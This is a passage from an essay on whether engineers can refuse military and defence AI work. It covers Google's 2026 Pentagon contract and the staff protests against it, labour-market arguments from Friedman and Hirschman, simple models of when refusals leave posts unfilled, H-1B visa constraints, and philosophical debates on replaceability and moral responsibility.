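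Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop Google from making a similar agreement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) writes that he did not think Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers left. He thought a few people who were hard to replace might change its mind, especially Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. Dean signed the court filing in support of Anthropic, but Turner does not think Dean used his influence to stop Google's own deal.

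On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, published a letter asking Pichai to reject classified military work (AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026)). They argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its AI on networks cut off from the internet. Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

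Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful purpose". It states that the technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this statement does not bind the Pentagon. The contract also requires Google to adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Experts thought the terms were weaker than OpenAI's, although neither company had published its full contract.

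Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a senior engineer in Android security who had worked at Google since 2017. Mayrhofer wrote to colleagues that Google's management had lost its moral compass. According to the website AskFuzz, he held a tenured professorship in Austria, so he had a secure job to go to. Dean left in August, but there is no public evidence that the contract was his reason. If it was, he left too late to influence the negotiations.

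The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, or roughly 0.5% of Alphabet's staff, compared with nearly 5% for the Maven letter. The gap may overstate the decline in objections. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some staff did not know about the letter or the deal, and employees who had seen colleagues lose their jobs had more reason to keep quiet. Google's position had also changed. In 2018 it could drop a small contract and expect only criticism. By 2026 it had seen the government punish Anthropic, and its main competitors had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

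Some DeepMind employees in London have since tried to organise a union. They want Google to restore its weapons pledge and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of voters supported the bid, but only existing union members at DeepMind took part. The union would represent about 1,000 people.

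### Surveys of AI workers

The best-known surveys of AI professionals on military work are now mainly of historical interest, because they predate the invasion of Ukraine and ChatGPT. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues (2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Of these, 58% strongly opposed AI researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents objected much less to other military uses, particularly logistics software.

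Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 American AI professionals at around the same time. Nearly four in ten felt positive about working on projects funded by the Defence Department, about as many were neutral, and roughly a quarter felt negative. Sampling error alone could put each share off by 6 to 8 percentage points. The survey's title quotes two answers, "Cool Projects" and "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine".

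The two surveys are compatible, because the first covered particular uses and the second covered a source of funding. An engineer can be willing to improve the army's supply chain and still refuse to build a drone that picks its own targets. Anthropic took a similar position in 2026.

More recent evidence comes mainly from letters and union votes, which measure how many people object strongly enough to act, but not how many of the other 99% of Google's staff approve of military work, are indifferent to it or are afraid to sign.

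### Engineers who choose defence work

Many engineers consider defence work a duty. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who set up Project Maven, argued in 2018 that Google's protesters had considered the people their software might help to kill but not the soldiers and allies it might save. Neither Work nor the protesters could be sure of the software's effects, since engineers do not control how commanders use a system after delivery.

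Other supporters of defence work argue that elected governments, not software companies, should decide how a country defends itself. Altman made a similar point during the Anthropic dispute, when he said it was bad for society if companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked whoever was in power. The weakness of this argument is that the law may lag behind the technology. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance.

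Some engineers have personal reasons for working with the military. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve made four technology executives lieutenant colonels so that they could advise it part-time. One was Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, whose family left Nigeria after an armed robbery. He has described his service as a way to repay the country that took them in. The others came from Meta, OpenAI and the AI start-up Thinking Machines. Some of these companies sell to the military, so the executives may also have had commercial motives.

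Engineers who want to do military work have more employers than in 2018. The research firm PitchBook counted about $49 billion of venture capital investment in defence technology in 2025, up from about $27 billion the year before. Anduril, which makes drones and other autonomous weapons, started in 2017, the year Google joined Project Maven. In June 2025 investors valued Anduril at $30.5 billion, more than double its valuation ten months earlier.

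Larger companies have tried to employ both kinds of engineer. Smith announced in October 2018 that Microsoft would keep selling to the military and that employees who objected could ask to move to other work. In February 2019 dozens of employees demanded that the company cancel a $480 million army contract for augmented-reality headsets, which display information over a soldier's view of the battlefield. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected governments. The headsets gave some soldiers headaches and nausea. In February 2025 Microsoft agreed to hand the programme to Anduril, whose founder, Palmer Luckey, had become famous for designing a virtual-reality headset.

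## Does a labour market let engineers refuse defence work?

A Microsoft engineer who objected to the army headsets could ask for other work or leave for another company. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that an employee is protected from coercion by an employer "because of other employers for whom he can work" (reprinted in National Review).

There is a strong argument that a labour market lets engineers refuse defence work. Their skills are useful in many industries, so someone who dislikes a missile company's work can design car brakes or medical scanners instead. A conscientious objector to a military draft usually has to convince officials that his beliefs are sincere, but an engineer can resign for any reason or none. Everyone who builds weapons in such an economy has chosen that job over others, so nobody has forced them.

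One of Friedman's examples was the Hollywood blacklist. From the late 1940s, film studios refused to hire writers they suspected of Communism, but some producers bought their scripts under false names because good scripts made money. One of these scripts, by Dalton Trumbo, won an Oscar in 1957. Friedman doubted that the writers would have found such work if the government had owned the film industry. But many of them earned much less than before, and some never worked in film again.

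### Formal and real freedom

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs would say that Friedman's argument establishes only formal freedom. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argued that people are formally free if the law protects their rights and nobody else owns them, but that real freedom also requires the means to do what they might want to do. He therefore proposed paying everyone the highest unconditional income the economy could sustain. In *Justifying Basic Income?*, Gough (1996) compared this idea with his own theory of human need.

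Widerquist (2011), in *Why we demand an unconditional basic income*, supports a basic income but thinks Van Parijs failed to explain why it must be enough to live on. The highest sustainable basic income might be too low for that. Widerquist bases his own case on people's power to refuse work.

Omid Kokabee, who said that Iran imprisoned him for refusing military projects, lacked even the formal freedom to refuse. An American engineer with two years' savings has that freedom and can afford to use it. An engineer with large debts and a sick child, whose health insurance comes with the job, may legally resign but can hardly afford to. A basic income would help that engineer a little, but another employer who offered similar pay and insurance would help far more.

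### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman, who had fled Berlin in 1933, described two responses to an organisation that behaves badly. People can leave it, which he called *exit*, or try to change it from within, which he called *voice*. He teased Friedman for suggesting that parents could express their views of a school directly by withdrawing their children, since most people would think it more direct to state those views.

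Exit and voice can strengthen each other, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice if the people who care most leave first. Hirschman saw this on Nigeria's railways, where the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries. Managers could ignore their departure because the state covered the railway's losses. He argued that loyalty delays exit and gives voice more time to work.

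A weapons project continues after an engineer resigns unless her employer cannot replace her or she persuades others to oppose it. Google's employees ended the company's part in Project Maven mainly by protesting, since far more of them signed the letter than resigned. An authoritarian state may even welcome emigration if it removes critics, as the Stanford team suggested about Iran.

### A rule for when someone refuses

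A simple rule describes when a worker refuses a job:

$$M > W - O$$

*W* is the pay. *O* is the *outside option*, the best job or life the worker could have instead, net of the costs of moving to it. *M* is the moral cost of the job, the extra pay the worker would need to do work she thinks is wrong, though for some people no amount would be enough.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence company pays an engineer $180,000 a year. Her best alternative pays $170,000, but changing jobs would cost her $10,000, so it is worth $160,000 in the first year. She refuses the defence work if avoiding it on moral grounds is worth more than $20,000 to her. If her best alternative were worth only $60,000, avoiding the work would have to be worth more than $120,000 to her, so the same moral objection could lead her to refuse in the first case and stay in the second.

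Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, use a similar rule. In their model, a worker accepts a job if

$$w - c - \theta_i I(j) \geq u$$

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the effort the job takes, and *u* is the value of the outside option. $I(j)$ is how immoral job *j* is considered to be, and $\theta_i$ is how much worker *i* minds doing immoral work. The moral cost *M* is $\theta_i I(j)$. The model predicts that jobs considered more immoral pay more and attract the workers who mind least.

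### When refusals leave posts empty

Refusals reduce what a weapons programme can do only if they leave it short of people. If *P* people have the necessary skill, a share *s* of them refuse and the programme needs *N*, the number of empty posts is

$$V = \max\,(0,\; N - (1 - s)P)$$

The table uses invented numbers for two groups of engineers.

| | Programmers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| People with the skill | 100,000 | 200 |
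| Share who refuse | 20% | 30% |
| People still willing | 80,000 | 140 |
| People needed | 10,000 | 150 |
| Empty posts | 0 | 10 |
| Share who must refuse before any post stays empty | over 90% | over 25% |

The effect of refusing depends on *replaceability*, or how easily the employer can fill the place of someone who refuses. The 20,000 programmers who refuse change nothing because they are easy to replace, while the 60 specialists leave ten posts empty.

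The example assumes that everyone without a moral objection will take the job. In practice, most of the 80,000 willing programmers already have other jobs, and the programme has to attract one in eight of them. If its usual pay is too low, it must offer more, so refusals raise the state's wage bill instead of leaving posts unfilled. The programme can also train more specialists, but this takes years.

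### Higher pay for work that people consider immoral

Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned a lot partly because people considered their work disreputable. Schneider and colleagues tested whether modern industries also pay more for work that people consider immoral. They asked people in Switzerland to rate how moral or immoral industries such as weapons manufacturing, tobacco and lending were, and compared the ratings with wages from a national survey for 2010–16.

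In the first set of industries, which the researchers chose themselves, hourly pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in perceived immorality. They then asked assistants who did not know the purpose of the study to choose a different set. In that set, the premium was 7.4% when students rated the industries and 9.1% when a broadly representative sample of the public did. These figures adjust for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and location, among other things. However, industries differ in ways the data do not cover, and the researchers did not estimate a separate premium for weapons.

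They therefore also created small labour markets in a laboratory, where 240 participants competed for the same simple task over 15 rounds. In some markets the job was to give a client honest advice. In the others it was to give false advice that would probably cost the client money and reduce a donation for treating children with malaria. Pay for the honest job settled at around 2.9 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest job paid about 2.6 francs more. The pay gap did not shrink as participants gained experience. Firms filled fewer than four dishonest jobs per round on average, compared with about six honest ones, so refusals left posts empty despite the higher pay.

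A rich state can easily afford such premiums. Paying 10% more to each of 10,000 programmers earning $150,000 would cost $150 million a year, while the US defence budget is over $800 billion. The premium can also disappear when people admire defence work. In Ukraine, defence technology jobs pay slightly less than IT jobs generally, partly because they protect workers from the draft.

### Drafts and closed borders

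Friedman's argument assumes that an engineer who quits loses only a job. In Russia and Ukraine, he may also lose his protection from being called up, and some Iranian engineers do military research in place of ordinary service. The alternative to defence work can then be fighting at the front, and few moral objections to an office job outweigh that risk.

Friedman would have agreed that this is coercion. He listed the peacetime draft among the things governments should not do, and in 1970 a presidential commission he served on recommended ending the US draft, which ended in 1973. He could have added that a choice of employers still helps under a draft. A Russian programmer keeps his deferment at any accredited IT company, including one that makes civilian software. This argument is weaker for Ukraine, where few jobs outside the defence industry protect workers from mobilisation.

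An exit ban removes foreign employers from the market but leaves the domestic ones. A web developer in Kyiv can still choose among many companies, but a rocket engine specialist may have only one or two possible employers in the country, so the ban removes most of the alternatives in her field.

### Specialists with one employer

*Who Protects the Worker?*, the Free to Choose Network's summary of one of Friedman's lectures, concedes that workers with only one possible employer have very little protection. Many weapons specialists are in this position, because only governments and their contractors design warheads.

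Friedman also argued, in a chapter reprinted as Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, that competitive capitalism separates economic power from political power, so that one can offset the other. Defence is a difficult case for this claim because the government is the main customer. An engineer may have a dozen possible employers that all sell to the same defence ministry and accept the same conditions. In 2026 a researcher who objected to the Pentagon's terms for AI could move from OpenAI to Google and find that Google had signed a similar contract.

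Defenders of the market can reply that a physicist can refuse to design warheads by taking a job in another field, such as modelling weather or financial markets. But she has to start again among people with more experience, and she can't show new employers most of her past work because it is secret. Her alternatives are therefore much worse than a programmer's.

She is also much harder to replace. The engineers whose refusal would do the most damage to a weapons programme are often those who would lose the most by refusing. But their scarcity gives them more influence if they stay, as long as managers believe they might leave.

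### Visas tied to an employer

Engineers on an H-1B visa can work in the United States only for an employer that has petitioned for them. Shen (2026) sets out the rules in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Since 2017, workers have been allowed to stay for up to 60 days after a job ends, or until their authorised period ends if that is sooner, but they may not work during that time. If a new employer files a petition in time, they can often start once it is filed, without waiting for approval.

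In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed to abolish the 60-day grace period. According to the official summary, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), the aim was to restore a direct link between a worker's status and the job that justified it. De Guzman (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* that, under the proposal, the government could treat some workers as removable as soon as they stopped working for their sponsor. The public could comment until 10 November.

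It has also become harder for workers who lose their jobs to get visitor status while they look for new ones. *The B-2 Bridge Is Collapsing* (2026), an article by the American law firm Duane Morris, reports that officials have questioned and denied far more of these applications since late 2025. A worker who has to leave the country may need a new employer willing to pay the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Grads Seeking H-1B Status Avoid $100,000 Trump Fee* reported that the fee does not apply when officials approve a change or extension of status for someone already in the country.

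The fee's future is uncertain. A judge blocked it, and an appeals court refused in July 2026 to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). But President Trump has extended the order behind the fee while the court fight continues (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*).

The refusal rule gives a rough idea of what these changes could do. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example, with a $180,000 job and a $160,000 alternative, is on an H-1B visa. If she fails to find a new sponsor in time, she must go home to a job worth $40,000. With invented odds of 50% with the grace period and 10% without it, her outside option is

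$$O_{60} = 0.5 \times 160{,}000 + 0.5 \times 40{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

$$O_{0} = 0.1 \times 160{,}000 + 0.9 \times 40{,}000 = 52{,}000$$

She would now refuse only if the moral cost exceeded $80,000 with the grace period, or $128,000 without it. A citizen in the same job would refuse if it exceeded $20,000.

She can avoid much of this risk by finding a new sponsor before she resigns. This works if she has months to plan, but not if her manager assigns her to a targeting project and dismisses her days later for declining it. Secrecy and arms export rules also keep most visa holders away from weapons projects, so they are more likely to face the dilemma over dual-use software, which a company can sell to the military without telling everyone who wrote it.

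### Work with a hidden purpose

Engineers can refuse only work they know about. Most of Google's staff heard about Project Maven only months after the company had joined it. Engineers who build general tools may never know that a military uses them. The people who wrote the public image-recognition program used in Russia's V2U drone had no practical way to refuse the Russian army.

Uncertainty about how their work will be used also weakens engineers' motive to refuse. If an engineer would need an extra $50,000 a year to work knowingly on a weapon, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that her code will end up in one, the expected moral cost is $5,000 a year, too little to make her leave under the earlier numbers. If thousands of engineers each made this reasonable choice, some of them would be building weapons.

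A defender of the market can reply that competition discourages companies from deceiving their staff, because those that do get a bad reputation, and that engineers can ask about customers before they accept a job. This may help people in large companies where colleagues leak information, but it helps less in classified work, where leaking is a crime. Contracts could do more if they included the individual right of refusal that some Google DeepMind employees want, which would let engineers act on what they learn after joining.

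Licences for published software offer little protection. Meta's licence for Llama banned military use, but this did not stop Chinese military researchers.

### Artificial intelligence and programmers' bargaining power

AI systems can now do much of the routine programming that companies used to give to junior staff. This could weaken programmers' power to refuse defence work, because they would find it harder to get other jobs and employers would find it easier to do without them.

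In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom probably explain part of the fall, although similar patterns appeared in other jobs that AI can do. A young programmer with fewer job offers needs a stronger objection to defence work before refusing it.

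The effect on employers could matter more. In the earlier example, the military needed 10,000 of 100,000 programmers. If AI let each of them do the work of five, it would need only 2,000, and more than 98% of all programmers would have to refuse before any post stayed empty. The shortage of specialists would be even easier to remove, because the 140 who were willing could do the work of 150 if AI made them about 7% more productive.

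AI probably helps less with secret weapons work, because its training data contain few records of failed warhead tests. Experienced engineers still have to check the results, and they could gain bargaining power if employers need fewer junior staff but depend more on senior ones. The companies that own the best models also gain the power to refuse, as Anthropic did, but the Pentagon soon found replacements. Because there are only a handful of these companies, a government can pressure each of them more easily than it can pressure 100,000 programmers.

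### "Someone else will do it"

An engineer may wonder why she should refuse a defence job if the employer can fill it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams described this problem in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). In his example, George, a chemist with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If George declines, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more zeal.

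Someone who judges actions only by their results would probably tell George to accept, because his family would benefit and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that people are responsible for what they do in a way that they are not responsible for what others do, and that George's opposition to such weapons is part of who he is. He thought that asking George to set aside that opposition whenever doing so would produce better results was an attack on his integrity.

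William MacAskill argued nearly the opposite in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). In his view, someone who takes a morally controversial job may add little harm, because another person would have done the work, and can do a lot of good by giving away much of the pay.

Part of this dispute is about facts. When one person refuses, the employer may have to raise pay slightly to replace her, and at the higher pay it may hire fewer people. The expected fall in the number employed is

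$$\Delta L = \frac{\varepsilon_D}{\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_D}$$

$\varepsilon_S$ is the percentage rise in the number of willing workers when pay rises by 1%, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the percentage fall in the number the employer wants. Suppose, again with invented values, that $\varepsilon_D$ is 0.2 because the military will pay almost anything for the staff it needs. If $\varepsilon_S$ is 3 for programmers, each refusal reduces employment by 0.2/3.2, or one sixteenth of a person. If $\varepsilon_S$ is 0.1 for specialists, each refusal reduces it by 0.2/0.3, or two thirds of a person. In this example, someone else does nearly all the work that a programmer refuses, but only a third of the work that a specialist refuses.

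Schneider and colleagues used another laboratory market, with 354 participants, to test how people behave when a job is certain to be done even if they refuse it. The employer always filled four posts, using a computer if nobody else would take the job at a reasonable price. The job involved spreading a false claim about gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Workers could give up a little of their pay to move less money.

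Before the market opened, the researchers tested which participants would lie for money at a charity's expense. Of those who would not, 79% offered to do the job, compared with 97% of the others. The job paid about half a franc more than harmless work. One participant left the experiment and gave up most of the earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations.

Their refusals could have made things worse. Across the markets where workers could help or harm the charity, the more honest participants gave up pay to improve the result in 40% of their jobs, compared with 16% for the others. George faced the same choice, with a less scrupulous replacement ready to take the job. But the workers who took the harmful job reduced the harm more often than the researchers had predicted, perhaps because the job paid better or because they felt guilty. The experiment can show that many people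 share Williams's intuition, but not whether they are right.

Refusing can also have effects beyond the post itself, such as informing the public or encouraging colleagues. These effects depend on other people knowing about the refusal. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, his colleagues did not know why.

A related excuse is that one engineer's contribution is too small to matter. Jonathan Glover answered it in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The following week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager this time, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that harms too small to notice still add up. An engineer who writes one of 10,000 parts of a weapon's software is still responsible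 for some of what it does, unless the part would have existed without her.

### Are those who accept more responsible?

A labour market with many employers makes engineers who accept defence work more responsible for it, because those who could easily have refused cannot say they had no choice. Under the refusal rule, it also matters how much an engineer would lose by refusing. An engineer who takes a weapons job when she could have had another for $20,000 less has shown that any objection she had was worth less than $20,000 to her. A visa holder who would have lost $128,000 by refusing has shown much less about her beliefs.

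But someone can be fully responsible without having had an alternative. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) that what matters is why a person acted. A Ukrainian engineer may be barred from leaving the country and may face the draft if he quits. If he builds drones because he wants to defend his city, and would do so anyway, the exit ban does not reduce his responsibility for them.

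Responsibility can bring credit as well as blame. If the drones protect civilians from an invasion, the engineer deserves more credit because he chose the work freely. If they hit a hospital, he shares responsibility with the commanders who selected the target and the government that sent them, and his share depends partly on what he could have foreseen. The engineer who refuses is also responsible for her choice, including its consequences for people the weapon might have protected.
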